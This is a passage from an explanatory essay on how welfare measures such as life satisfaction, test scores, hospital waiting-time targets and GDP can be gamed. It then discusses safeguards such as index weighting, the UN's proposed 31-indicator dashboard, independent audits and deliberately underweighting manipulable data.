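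Officials don't decide policy by the WELLBY alone. According to *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK Treasury's manual for assessing spending proposals, they must consider risks, the distribution of benefits, and effects they cannot express in money, as well as a project's ratio of benefits to costs. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that in June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the well-being guidance. She referred to the 2021 document and added that the new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of well-being.

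### Reasons to distort the answers

Happiness researchers Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer trust survey data on happiness largely because little has depended on them. In *The use of happiness research for public policy* (Frey and Stutzer, 2011), they argue that the data would become less trustworthy if a government made average happiness its target, because both the government and survey respondents would then have reasons to distort them.

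A government that wants a higher happiness score can exploit many small decisions about how the score is produced. These include whether the survey covers prisoners, people with mental illnesses and illegal residents, how to treat people who don't reply, and how to weight the questions if the score combines several. If the existing measure doesn't improve, ministers can commission a new one, which is cheap to do with happiness surveys.

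Respondents may want to raise or lower the score. If unhappy regions receive more money, their residents have a reason to report being less happy than they are, and they face no penalty for lying to an interviewer. The official figure would then understate welfare there. Frey and Stutzer connect both distortions with Goodhart's law. They would rather use happiness research to inform public debate and the choice of political institutions than give the state a number to maximise.

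The argument about respondents seems the weaker of the two. In a sample of 1,000, someone who answers 0 instead of 7 lowers the average by 0.007 points, which is very unlikely to bring their region any money. Misreporting would probably become widespread only if people answered out of loyalty or anger, or if somebody organised it.

Organised misreporting has happened in a student satisfaction survey. In 2008 a recording emerged of staff at Kingston University in London urging psychology students to give the university high marks in the National Student Survey, on the grounds that a poor ranking would make the students' degrees less valuable to employers. The students had a personal reason to comply, and the staff could speak to all of them together. A government would find it much harder to influence a random sample of the population, unless people were afraid of it.

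Nobody seems to have shown that any government has distorted national data on life satisfaction. Frey and Stutzer's examples of distortion all concern other statistics. Several European governments used creative accounting to meet the debt and deficit limits for joining the euro. In the 1980s the British government based its headline unemployment figure on the number of people claiming benefits, then repeatedly changed the benefit rules. All but one of the changes lowered the figure. In *The dangers of happiness*, Ormerod only predicts that governments will try to manipulate any measure of happiness they construct.

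Governments' clean record is only mildly reassuring, because they have had little to gain from cheating. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) reports the share of people with low life satisfaction as one of seven headline measures, alongside GDP per person and trust in government. No minister is likely to lose office over that figure. Small distortions could also go unnoticed, since changing the question order or how statisticians handle people who don't reply can look like an ordinary improvement in method.

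## What makes the gap easy or hard to exploit

Schools and hospitals have worked under numerical targets for decades, and researchers have checked some of those targets against measures that carried no reward, with widely differing results. When Kentucky began rewarding schools for test scores, pupils made large gains on the state's test but much smaller gains, or none, on a national test. A similarly crude target for English emergency departments seems to have saved lives. Six conditions explain much of the difference and also apply to a national welfare index.

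### Six conditions

An official who needs a higher score will usually start with the easiest way to raise it. The harm depends on whether that method also helps people, and on how far it can raise the score. Suppose a hospital must take 1,000 people off its waiting list. It can phone everyone on the list and cross off the 200 who have moved away or recovered, which takes little effort and helps nobody. To remove the other 800 it has to operate on them, so four fifths of the improvement is real. If a clerk can delete names at will, the hospital can meet the target without operating on anybody. Baker's model accounts for how strongly a method moves the index, but not for how far the method can move it before running out.

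Ways to improve the figures without improving welfare are most common where the people being judged also report the figures, as local officials in China did with air pollution.

A third condition is how much the index omits, and whether people know in advance what it omits. Daniel Koretz, a Harvard researcher on testing, compares a school test to a political poll in Education Week (2008). A poll of 1,000 voters can predict an election because no campaign knows whom the pollster will call. A campaign that had the list could spend its whole budget on those 1,000 people, and the results would be a poor guide to how everyone else would vote. Similarly, a test samples a small part of what pupils should know, which does little harm until teachers have a strong reason to concentrate on that part. Koretz adds that scores can become inflated even if every question fits the curriculum perfectly.

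How easily the gap can be exploited also depends on whether errors average out or add up. *A Measured Approach* (Koretz, 2008) likens consistent errors to a bathroom scale that always shows you as lighter than you are. Suppose an index averages 25 indicators, each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The standard deviation of the index's error is then 10/√25, or 2 points. But if policy can raise every indicator by 4 points without helping anyone, the index rises by the full 4. Adding more indicators reduces this effect only if policy can't easily inflate the new ones too. If policy can inflate only 5 of the 25, the index rises by 0.8 points.

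Pressure makes officials push harder on every method they have of raising the measure, including those that improve real welfare, so strong pressure isn't always harmful. The pressure can also be weaker than the official stakes suggest. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) describes American states that required pupils to pass an exam to finish high school. These states allowed between 2 and 12 retakes, and more than four fifths of them offered another route to a diploma.

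The last condition is how soon the damage shows. A minister who expects to move on in two years has little reason to avoid harm that takes ten years to appear. Betting markets may not correct this. *Issues with Futarchy* gives the hypothetical example of a policy that raises welfare for 20 years and then ruins it for 100. A trader who spots a price that is wrong by 10 percent earns 10 percent if the bet settles within a year, but only about 0.5 percent a year if it settles in 20 years, so most traders would put their money elsewhere.

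### Test scores in Kentucky and Chicago

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a new state test, gave cash to schools that beat their targets and threatened the others with sanctions. Samples of pupils in the state also sat a federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP could serve as an audit measure, meaning a second measure of the same thing that brings schools neither rewards nor penalties. Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the two tests in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998). The gains below are in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

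| Subject and grade | Years | State test | NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, fourth grade | 1992–1994 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Maths, fourth grade | 1992–1996 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Maths, eighth grade | 1992–1996 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

A gain of 0.76 would take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the top quarter in two years. In maths, Kentucky's NAEP scores did rise, by roughly a quarter as much as scores on the state test, but NAEP maths scores were rising nationwide at the time, so the state's rewards may have contributed little.

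The state test and NAEP cover somewhat different material, so part of the gap could come from things children learned that NAEP doesn't test. That is hard to believe for reading, because children who had improved so much should have done at least a little better on another reading test. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state test's gains were "bogus".

Even a test without rewards, such as NAEP, can mislead if the mix of people who take it changes. Kentucky's fourth-grade NAEP reading score rose between 1994 and 1998, while the share of pupils whom schools excluded from the test, mostly because of disabilities, went from 4 to 10 percent. A book chapter from the Hoover Institution argues that these exclusions best explain the gain. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher reached the opposite conclusion after comparing the excluded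 children with similar children who had taken the state test.

Recent gaps are much smaller than Kentucky's. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) use data from 2009 to 2024 to estimate that state tests overstate progress on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Kentucky's reading gap was about sixteen times that, but it came in the first years of a new test, when theories of score inflation predict the largest gaps. State results are also less noisy than NAEP's, because nearly every pupil takes the state tests, while NAEP samples about 1,750 pupils per subject and grade in each state. Once statisticians allow for the bias and noise, state results in some cases predict the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's own results do. Comparing states does not fully cancel the overstatement, since estimates of the correlation between state-test and NAEP trends range from about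 0.5 to 0.9.

In 1996 Chicago began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) compared later scores with the city's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. Scores on the test used for these decisions rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, but younger pupils made no extra progress on a state exam that had no consequences for them. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, held more back pre-emptively and moved teaching time away from science and social studies. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggests that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from pupils trying harder.

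Some teachers simply cheated. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classes with two signs of it. One was a large jump in scores followed by a very small gain or a fall the next year. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers in a row. Honest classes sometimes show both by chance, so the number of cheating classes is at least

B − N × S × A

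where N is the number of classes, B is the number with both signs, and S and A are the shares of honest classes with each sign. If 5 percent of 1,000 honest classes showed each sign, chance would produce about 2.5 classes with both. If 40 classes had both, at least 37 would have cheated. This version assumes that the two signs are unrelated in honest classes, which Jacob and Levitt relax in their actual estimates.

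The study found serious cheating in about 200 classes a year, or 4 to 5 percent. After 1996, cheating rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils but not in the others, where the new rules posed little threat. Cheating was less common where it took more work, such as in mixed-grade rooms where pupils sat two different exams at once. Pupils in the suspect classes lost most of their gains the following year, while pupils in classes with equally large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept most of theirs. When Chicago later retested more than 100 classes under supervision, scores in the suspect classes fell by more than a year's worth of learning.

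Cheating can't explain most of the rise in Chicago's scores. If it raised scores by a full standard deviation in 5 percent of classes, the city's average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. Changes in what teachers taught and how hard pupils tried probably mattered more.

In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, the testing researcher Richard Phelps attributes inflated scores to lax security, whether the stakes are high or low. Security clearly matters, as the mixed-grade rooms suggest. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Chicago's weaker and stronger classes took the same tests, and cheating rose only where the stakes had risen most.

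A pass mark also makes the gap easy to exploit, because a school can raise its pass rate by coaching only the pupils just below the mark. Suppose 10 of a school's 100 pupils are 2 points short of passing. If coaching raises each of their scores by 2 points, the pass rate rises by 10 percentage points but the average score rises by only 0.2 points. Ho and Polikoff find some evidence that this practice is widespread, although its effect on pupils' results is unclear.

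### Waiting times in English hospitals

From about 2001 the British government put hospitals in England under pressure that critics called "targets and terror". It published a star rating for each hospital, and managers who missed the main targets could lose their jobs. It cut the longest permitted wait for a planned operation in steps, from 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005. Emergency departments had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of patients within four hours.

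*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) collects evidence of how hospitals and ambulance services gamed these targets. Auditors found that nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting about 6,000 patients. Later spot checks found deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 trusts. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and about a third of the services "corrected" some response times to fall below that limit. Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside to delay the start of the four-hour limit. Officially, 96 percent of emergency patients got through the department within four hours in 2004–05, but in an independent survey only about 77 percent of patients said they had.

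In the worst example, an eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients without falsifying any figures. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 people lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

The waiting list targets appear to have done more good than this record alone suggests. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which has a very similar health service but did not adopt the English regime. The share of patients waiting longer than 6, 9 and 12 months fell in England relative to Scotland. The size of the effect depended on whether they used published or unpublished data, but both showed a relative fall. In a 2010 follow-up, the same researchers looked for signs that shortening waits had made care worse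 elsewhere, and found none. Cases like Bristol did occur, but apparently too rarely to show up in the averages.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, studies the four-hour target in England's emergency departments. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly with each extra minute of waiting, but in England it rose sharply just before 240 minutes. The paper uses the waits of patients far from the deadline to estimate what the pattern would have been without this spike. The target cut waits by about 20 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people, some of whom probably did not need a bed.

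Deaths within 30 days fell by about 14 percent among the affected patients, which suggests that the spike was not just gaming. Emergency departments can't easily falsify that figure, because other authorities register deaths. Comparisons between patients with more and less serious conditions, and between more and less crowded hospitals, suggest that the shorter waits saved the lives, not the extra admissions. The study's main weakness is that every English hospital had the target. Its results therefore depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the target, which no group of untreated hospitals can confirm.

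### Why one crude target misled and another helped

Self-reporting doesn't explain the difference between these cases. English hospitals recorded their own waiting times, while an outside contractor marked most of Kentucky's test. The English figures were easier to falsify, yet the waiting-time policy worked better than Kentucky's.

The ways of improving the measure differed more. A shorter wait is good for a patient in itself, and for someone with a heart attack or an infection it can also mean earlier treatment. When a hospital hired more staff or found beds faster, W and V rose together. Hospitals could afford to do this because health budgets were growing quickly. Budgets also grew in Scotland, so money alone can't explain England's faster progress. Hospitals also faked some improvements, but they ran out of ways to do so sooner. A patient dropped from a waiting list still needs the operation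 and is likely to complain, and a patient left in an ambulance keeps that ambulance from its next call.

A Kentucky teacher could raise scores by having pupils practise the kinds of question that appeared most often on the test. This was legal, cost little and could fill as much of the school year as the teacher liked. Parents who saw a higher score could not know whether their child read better. Any trouble caused by neglected skills appeared years later in someone else's classroom, whereas a serious mistake in an emergency department can kill within days.

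Both governments applied strong pressure, which seems to have amplified the effects of whatever was the easiest way to raise the measured results substantially. In England that was mostly treating patients sooner, and in Kentucky it was mostly preparing students for one test.

### How easy is GDP to game?

*Issues with Futarchy* caricatures what might happen if betting markets chose policies by their effect on GDP. A law would require people to spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills, because each transfer would supposedly add $100 to GDP. The example fails because GDP excludes gifts of money, which pay for no goods or services. If people gave up an hour of paid work to do this, GDP would fall.

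The law would work if people had to sell each other something, as parents do when they pay each other for childcare. Britain has about 8 million families with dependent children. If half of them paired up and each paid the other £13 an hour for 20 hours of childcare a week, each family would earn about £13,500 a year from the other. GDP would rise by about £54 billion, or just under 2 percent, which is more than Britain's economy has grown in many recent years.

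Parents wouldn't do this unprompted, because the payments are taxable. A parent with another job might owe about £3,500 a year on them. But a government that wanted the higher figure could return the money as a childcare subsidy, and the new tax receipts would roughly cover it. The scheme would still require paperwork and inspections, and many children would be looked after in another family's home instead of their own.

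Childcare is only part of families' unpaid work. The Office for National Statistics valued all such work in Britain at £1.24 trillion in 2016, about 63 percent of GDP. The American equivalent for 2010 was only 26 percent, mainly because statisticians there used lower wages and a narrower list of tasks. These figures are very rough, but either one leaves room for a large error. No government could move all of this work into the market, because people would rarely pay others to do some of it. Some has moved, though, without anyone trying to raise GDP. Counting unpaid household work would have added 37 percent to American GDP in 1965 and 26 percent in 2010, so GDP grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than paid and unpaid work together.

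Governments have other levers, and some go further than others:

- **Pointless public jobs.** Statisticians usually value government services at what they cost, because nobody buys them. Hiring 100,000 unemployed people at £30,000 each to shuffle paper would add £3 billion to Britain's GDP, or 0.1 percent. A full 1 percent would take a million people.
- **Longer hours.** Denmark abolished a public holiday from 2024 to help pay for defence. One more working day is about 0.4 percent of a working year, so GDP could rise by up to that much.
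- **Foreign firms' assets.** Ireland first reported growth of 26 percent for 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets there. Most Irish people were no richer for it. The same assets would have added well under 1 percent to American GDP, so this lever works best for small countries.

Some people argue, with good reason, that GDP is very hard to game. A false sale has to match the records of a buyer, a seller and a tax office. GDP is also so large that most tricks barely change it, and many policies that do change it, such as better roads or lower inflation, make people better off. Defenders add that broader measures of welfare track GDP closely, so correcting its faults would seldom change a decision.

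The last argument is the weakest, because a close correlation across countries is weak evidence of how GDP would rank two bills, or of what policies nobody has tried yet would do. The other arguments are stronger, but they mainly show that GDP is hard to inflate through fraud or quick tricks. Where statisticians are independent, inflating GDP secretly is hard, but it is much easier to do openly, by passing laws that move unpaid work into the market or lengthen the working week. A government that enacted whatever raised GDP would find such laws quickly.

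### Questions to ask about an index

The six conditions become questions that one can put to any index. The answers for GDP assume an independent statistical office.

| Question | GDP | Life expectancy | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can policy cheaply raise the index without helping people, and how far? | Yes, by several percent, though mostly slowly | Very little | Yes, by changing the question order or who answers |
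| Do the people under judgement control the figures? | Not directly, and tax and trade records provide a check | Rarely, since doctors and registrars record deaths | Partly, because officials can redesign the survey |
| What does the index leave out? | Leisure, health, unpaid work, inequality | Everything except survival | Less, though people also want things besides satisfaction |
| Do its errors add up? | Yes, if policy keeps moving work into the market | Seldom | Yes, if most people lower their expectations |
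| How strong is the pressure? | Strong | Moderate | Weak so far |
| How soon does damage show? | Often after years, as with exhausted forests | At once for deaths, after decades for unhealthy habits | Perhaps never, if people adapt |

The first question deserves the most weight. The hospitals' four-hour target did badly on several of the other questions but still helped, because the main way to meet it was to treat people sooner.

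Life expectancy is the hardest of the three to inflate. One known trick is to reclassify births. The Soviet Union did not count very premature babies as live births if they died within a week, which lowered its reported infant mortality. But this trick adds little to life expectancy, and the gain can't be repeated. If a country with 4 infant deaths per 1,000 births recorded half of them as stillbirths, each removed death would add about 80 years to the total for 1,000 people, so life expectancy would rise by 0.16 years, or about two months.

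Of life expectancy, GDP and life satisfaction, life satisfaction is the easiest to exploit. *Issues with Futarchy* suggests that measures that capture more of what people care about are generally easier to corrupt. Life expectancy and life satisfaction fit that pattern well. GDP fits it less well, because it omits a great deal and still leaves room for large errors.

An index that is hard to inflate can still be a poor guide to welfare. A ministry that maximised life expectancy would have few ways to cheat, but it would still have reason to cut home care that improves people's lives without extending them.

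## Safeguards in how the index is built and measured

Adding omitted goods, such as home care, to an index and choosing better weights can reduce its error. Errors in how people take and report the measurements require independent agencies and outside checks.

### Counting more things

Hanson accepts that leaving things people value out of a national index would do harm, but sees no reason to leave them out just because they are hard to measure. Schools do have such a reason, because a teacher whose salary depended on a very noisy measure of pupils' curiosity could lose thousands of pounds through bad luck, and would want higher pay to make up for the risk. Speculators are nearly risk-neutral, meaning that they care about their average winnings and hardly at all about how much those winnings vary. They also only forecast, so they do no hidden work that a badly designed reward could distort.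 Hanson concludes that the index should include every factor that contributes substantially to welfare, even if the best available measure is rather noisy.

Noise in the index still makes minor bills harder to judge, because small pricing mistakes are likely to persist. Suppose a trader knows that a bill would raise the index by 0.1 points more than the market price implies, while chance typically moves the published index by 1 point either way. The trader would need about 100 independent bets like this before the expected profit was as large as the typical total gain or loss from chance.

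The bigger problem is that departments, firms and local officials are also involved. Unlike speculators, they exert hidden effort, and each new component of the index gives them something new to inflate.

Baker's model can show when a new component is worth having. In the earlier example, a department could repair roads, clean the air or subsidise parents to look after each other's children. An index that ignored the air achieved at most 10 percent of the ideal gain. Now let the index count air quality too, but let the department fake the readings. Faking helps nobody and raises the index h times as much per unit of effort as cleaning the air does. If air quality has a weight of w and GDP a weight of 1, the index can achieve this share of the ideal gain:

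(1 + w)² / (2 × (5 + w² × (1 + h²)))

The best weight on air quality is 5/(1 + h²).

| Effect of faking compared with cleaning (h) | Share of ideal gain if w = 1 | Best weight (w) | Share with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5 | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 6% | 0.19 | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.05 | 10.5% |

Adding air quality to the index with the same weight as GDP backfires once h exceeds about 3.7. With the best weight, adding it always helps at least slightly. If nobody can fake the readings, the best weight in this example is five times that of GDP, because the childcare subsidy makes GDP a poor guide to welfare.

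The risk that officials will game new components therefore justifies giving some of them little weight, but it is a weak reason to exclude them. In practice, designers have to guess h before anyone has tried to fake anything, and a component with a tiny weight may not justify the cost of measuring it. A small weight also gives poor protection against the rare, enormous errors that can by themselves make a policy score highest. A ceiling on how much each component can add, like the HDI's ceiling on income, protects better against such errors, though it also ignores real gains above the ceiling.

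Another drawback of a broad index is that it gives power to whoever picks the components. GDP per person grew by 25 percent in the United States between 2010 and 2023 and by 17 percent in the European Union. On a broader index of well-being from the European Commission's research service, however, the EU gained 9.5 points and the United States only 1.2, according to *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe* by Brosio and Giovannini (2026), one of whom helped to produce the study behind the index. The broader index may well be closer to real welfare, but a government that could pick the components after seeing the data could often get the result it wanted.

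### Choosing the weights

Hanson would have elected representatives start with something like GDP and consider proposals to improve it. Supporters of a change would cite real or hypothetical choices where the new definition leads to a better option than the old one, and opponents would cite choices where it leads to a worse one. The representatives would then decide which definition's mistakes were easier to tolerate.

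For example, someone might propose counting unpaid childcare at the same hourly rate as paid childcare. Supporters could point out that the subsidy for parents who look after each other's children would no longer raise the index. Opponents might answer that if a shortage of nurseries forced parents to give up jobs they liked, the amended index would hide much of the loss.

Representatives who disagree about what welfare is may still agree about such cases. But amending the definition is slow and mostly closes gaps that someone has already noticed. Firms that profit from a gap will lobby to keep it open. Under Hanson's proposal, statistical agencies would also have to keep calculating the index under each old definition until all bets based on that definition were settled.

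Peter McCluskey suggested a more systematic method, which Hanson describes in a footnote. Representatives would choose only a pool of test cases, each requiring a judgment about which of two national outcomes is better. Private groups would propose indices, and speculators would bet on how often each index would get the cases wrong. The index with the lowest expected error rate would become official. Juries or the legislature would later judge a random sample of the cases to settle the bets.

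Since nobody knows which cases the jury will judge, a group cannot win by fitting its index to a few of them. But the jury must judge many cases to tell two good indices apart. If two indices disagree about 10 percent of cases, and the jury sides with the better one in 60 percent of those, it would have to judge about 1,000 random cases before the better index's lead was unlikely to be luck.

A more serious weakness is that the jury judges a random sample of policies, but governments don't choose policies at random. The sample will probably miss a rare case like the change in company law, which a thorough search for high scores would find. A better test would draw many of its cases from the policies that each index rates highest.

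Supporters of Ethereum, a blockchain network, have tried a similar method on a small scale. Their Deep Funding scheme divides money between the open-source software projects that the network relies on. According to Gitcoin, which funds such projects, AI models propose weights for all the projects and a human jury checks a sample. The organisers then use the model, or the mix of models, that best predicts the jury's answers. *Deep Funding* proposes a market version, in which traders would bet on the value a project would receive if somebody evaluated it.

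The results depend heavily on the jurors. *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes one who rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the organisers combined this answer with the others, Solidity received roughly a quarter of the funding. The juror may not have intended this, because the software didn't show jurors the effects of their answers. Taking medians can limit such damage. If three jurors give ratios of 3, 3 and 999, the average is 335 but the median is 3. The organisers also found it very hard to get busy experts to contribute many judgements.

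Gasquez (2025), in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, points out that schemes of this kind have no ground truth to check their weights against. A welfare jury would have the same problem, so a good score would show only that an index agrees with the jurors, who could themselves be wrong.

Weights can also come from what people say they want, as in Benjamin and colleagues' survey. *Counting What Counts* (2026), written for the United Nations by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, compares this method with others. Equal weights are easy to explain but essentially arbitrary. Experts' weights depend on the choice of experts and the wording of the question. Statistical methods can derive weights from the data, but this only hides the value judgements. For example, a method that gives more weight to indicators that move together would give little to air quality if it moved independently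 of the rest, even if people valued it highly. Preferences are a better basis, but they are hard to measure. The group notes that researchers have estimated how much people value longer lives, but have not yet derived weights for some other aspects of well-being.

Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences wouldn't be enough to set the weights, because the best weights also depend on how easily officials can fake the readings. A survey of how much people value clean air can't measure that. In the table above, clean air and good roads are equally valuable throughout, yet the best weight on air quality ranges from 5 to 0.05.

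### The UN's 31 indicators

A dashboard needs no weights because it reports the indicators side by side without adding them up. The UN Secretary-General appointed an expert group in May 2025, after member states asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. A year later the group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators.

| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
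| Current well-being | 14 | Disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Poverty, the richest 1 percent's share of wealth |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, natural resources |

Nearly half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which means many countries already collect them. The figures for several other indicators currently arrive two to four years late.

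A dashboard reports each indicator separately, so a government cannot use a gain in one to hide a loss in another. If income rises while loneliness and air pollution get worse, anyone can see all three changes. A dashboard also reduces optimisation pressure because it provides no single score for a ministry to maximise or a betting market to pay out on.

Officials can still inflate the indicators one at a time. If parents paid each other for childcare, two of the 31 indicators would appear to improve, because households would have more disposable income and spend less time on unpaid care. The dashboard measures education partly by the share of children who reach a minimum standard in reading and maths. This is better than counting years of schooling, but schools can raise the share by coaching the pupils just below that standard. The dashboard measures regional inequality by the share of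 rural people who live within 2 kilometres of an all-season road. A government could raise this share by building roads to villages that need a clinic much more.

A dashboard also leaves the weighting to whoever makes the decision. As the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP acknowledges, when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall. With 31 indicators, this will happen nearly every time. If an independent coin toss decided which of two policies did better on each indicator, one policy would win on all 31 about once in a billion comparisons. Real indicators are correlated, so clear winners are more common than that, but still rare.

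Ministers therefore have to weigh the indicators themselves, and they can do so privately after seeing the figures. Even if nothing had really changed and every indicator moved by chance, about half would improve in a given year, giving a minister around 15 improvements to announce.

Partly for these reasons, the group recommends developing a few headline indices to publish alongside the dashboard. The designers of an index have to state how they trade one thing off against another. Members could not agree on which indices to use, but they described two possibilities.

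One safeguard is to adjust household income for inequality, raising it for countries that are more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it for those that are less equal. The adjustment could use the Gini index, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one person has all the income. A simple version would multiply average income by (1 − Gini)/(1 − reference Gini). With a reference of 0.35, an average income of $30,000 would count as about $32,300 in a country with a Gini of 0.30 and about $25,400 in one with a Gini of 0.45.

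The other possibility starts with this adjusted income and lowers it further if health, the environment or other things fall short of a benchmark, such as the median. This would limit the effect of some false figures, because a government that faked its air quality could remove the penalty but not raise its score beyond that. But a country already above the benchmark would not improve its score by cleaning its air further.

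United Nations University argues that headline indices are crucial because fragmented indicators often fail to guide decisions. Bizikova, of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, warns that dashboards with too many indicators may be useful only to small groups of decision-makers and specialists, and prefers a limited set of headline measures.

Governments have not yet settled how many headline numbers to use. According to the United Nations (2026), views remained divided between none, a few and a single composite index. A paper drawing on more than 160 submissions went to member states in September 2026. Talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, and are due to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

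The same paper suggests that the new measures could eventually inform decisions about development finance. That would considerably increase the pressure to distort the figures. A poor country hoping for cheaper loans might even have a reason to make its figures look worse.

### Independent agencies and audits

Hanson wants the agencies that measure welfare to be independent of other institutions, with enough redundancy and monitoring to deter most corruption. Redundancy means that more than one agency measures the same thing. If the two agencies' figures are W₁ = V + e₁ and W₂ = V + e₂, then

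W₁ − W₂ = e₁ − e₂

Both agencies are measuring the same real welfare, V, so subtracting one figure from the other leaves only the difference between their errors, even though nobody knows V. If a policy raises one agency's figure by 4 points and the other's by 1, their errors must have changed by different amounts. This comparison doesn't show which agency is wrong, and it can't detect an error that both share. For example, two agencies that adjust for inflation with the same falsified price index may report the same wrong figure for economic growth.

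When an audit measure disagrees with the official figure, as in Kentucky's schools, the official figure is more likely to be wrong, because officials have less reason to inflate the audit. An audit usually needs only a sample, which makes it affordable but its results noisier.

Audits deter officials only if somebody acts on the results, but once careers depend on the audit measure, officials have a reason to inflate that too. One answer is to check a few figures at random and punish false ones heavily. If an official gains 10 from a false figure that goes unnoticed, and auditors check 5 percent of figures, the penalty must exceed 190 for lying to leave the official worse off on average. Random checks can work against falsified records, which auditors can prove, but they are much less useful against teaching to the test, which breaks no rule.

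Automatic recording makes false reports harder, as it did with China's pollution monitors, but officials may then interfere with the instruments. A cheaper safeguard is openness about methods. The UN expert group asks countries to publish each indicator's definition, source and known limitations, along with any change of method. If a statistical office moved the political questions to the end of a happiness survey and published the change, outsiders could discount the resulting jump in scores. The group also wants universities and civil society to produce their own analyses where governments may have a conflict of interest.

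Betting markets need further rules, because otherwise a market would pass a bill that raised measured happiness simply by removing prisoners and people with mental illnesses from the survey. Hanson would therefore not let markets approve proposals that substantially change how agencies measure welfare. He is also wary of letting them change the political process that defines welfare. If a treaty committed two countries to give each other's welfare more weight, elected representatives would have to approve that commitment separately from the rest of the treaty.

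Representatives could abuse their power over the definition too. To get a particular road built, they could add a term to the index that was very large if the road existed and zero if it didn't. Speculators would then have to agree that building the road would raise national welfare. Hanson suggests that courts could strike down such definitions, much as they stop tax laws from singling out a particular person too directly. Beyond that, the public would have to treat rigged definitions as a scandal. If even this failed, Hanson expects the country would end up with something like its current democracy.

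Courts would find some of these cases hard. A term for paved roads in mountainous districts sounds reasonable, even if only one district would benefit. Hanson also allows the definition to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so a court could not reject every term that mentions a policy.

These rules also leave many gaps. The childcare subsidy changes neither the definition of GDP nor how statisticians measure it, so a market could approve it without breaking any of the rules.

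### Giving easily manipulated figures less weight

A government can make manipulation less rewarding instead of trying to stop it. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that a decision-maker should commit in advance to giving such data less weight than seems justified.

Consider a government that wants to reward districts in proportion to their real performance v, but sees only a reported figure x. It rewards each district with b points for every point reported, plus or minus a constant. Districts exaggerate more when b is higher, and some are better at it than others:

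x = v + m × b × s

Here s is a district's skill at exaggerating and m is how easy the figure is to manipulate. In Frankel and Kartik's example, m is 1, v and s both have a variance of 1, and skill at exaggerating is unrelated to real performance. If the government sets the constant to cancel the average exaggeration, the average squared error in the rewards is

(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from responding too weakly to real differences between districts. The second is the error from rewarding exaggeration.

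| Policy | Weight (b) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the figures | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Keep re-estimating the weight | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Take the figures at face value | 1 | 1.00 |

A government that studied the figures before any reward depended on them would find them perfectly accurate and choose a weight of 1. Districts would then start to exaggerate, and the rewards would be as inaccurate as if the government had ignored the figures. If the government re-estimated the relationship between v and x, it would get a weight of 0.5. Using that weight would reduce exaggeration, so the next estimate would be 0.8. After more rounds of re-estimation, the weight would settle at 0.68.

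A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the figures the government currently receives. Lowering the weight slightly reduces exaggeration, which makes the figures noticeably more accurate, and the government still uses them almost as well. The best weight is therefore 0.59.

A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to, because at that weight districts exaggerate less, and the figures they report then justify a weight of 0.74. Critics could fairly complain that the government was ignoring good evidence, and each new minister would be tempted to raise the weight. A law that fixed the weight, or an independent body that set it, would make the commitment more credible.

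The best weight falls as manipulation gets easier, to about 0.25 when m is 5 instead of 1. But when skill at exaggerating is unrelated to performance, the best weight is never more than about a fifth below the weight reached by re-estimation. A government that regularly checks how informative its figures are therefore gets most of the benefit without any special commitment. If all districts exaggerated equally, it wouldn't need a lower weight, because it could subtract the exaggeration.

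Frankel and Kartik treat any response to the reward as pure gaming. But when officials can raise a figure by helping people, reducing its weight also gives them less reason to help. Underweighting is therefore much better suited to figures that local officials can make up than to the four-hour target in English hospitals, which mostly led staff to treat patients sooner.

### Keeping the weights uncertain

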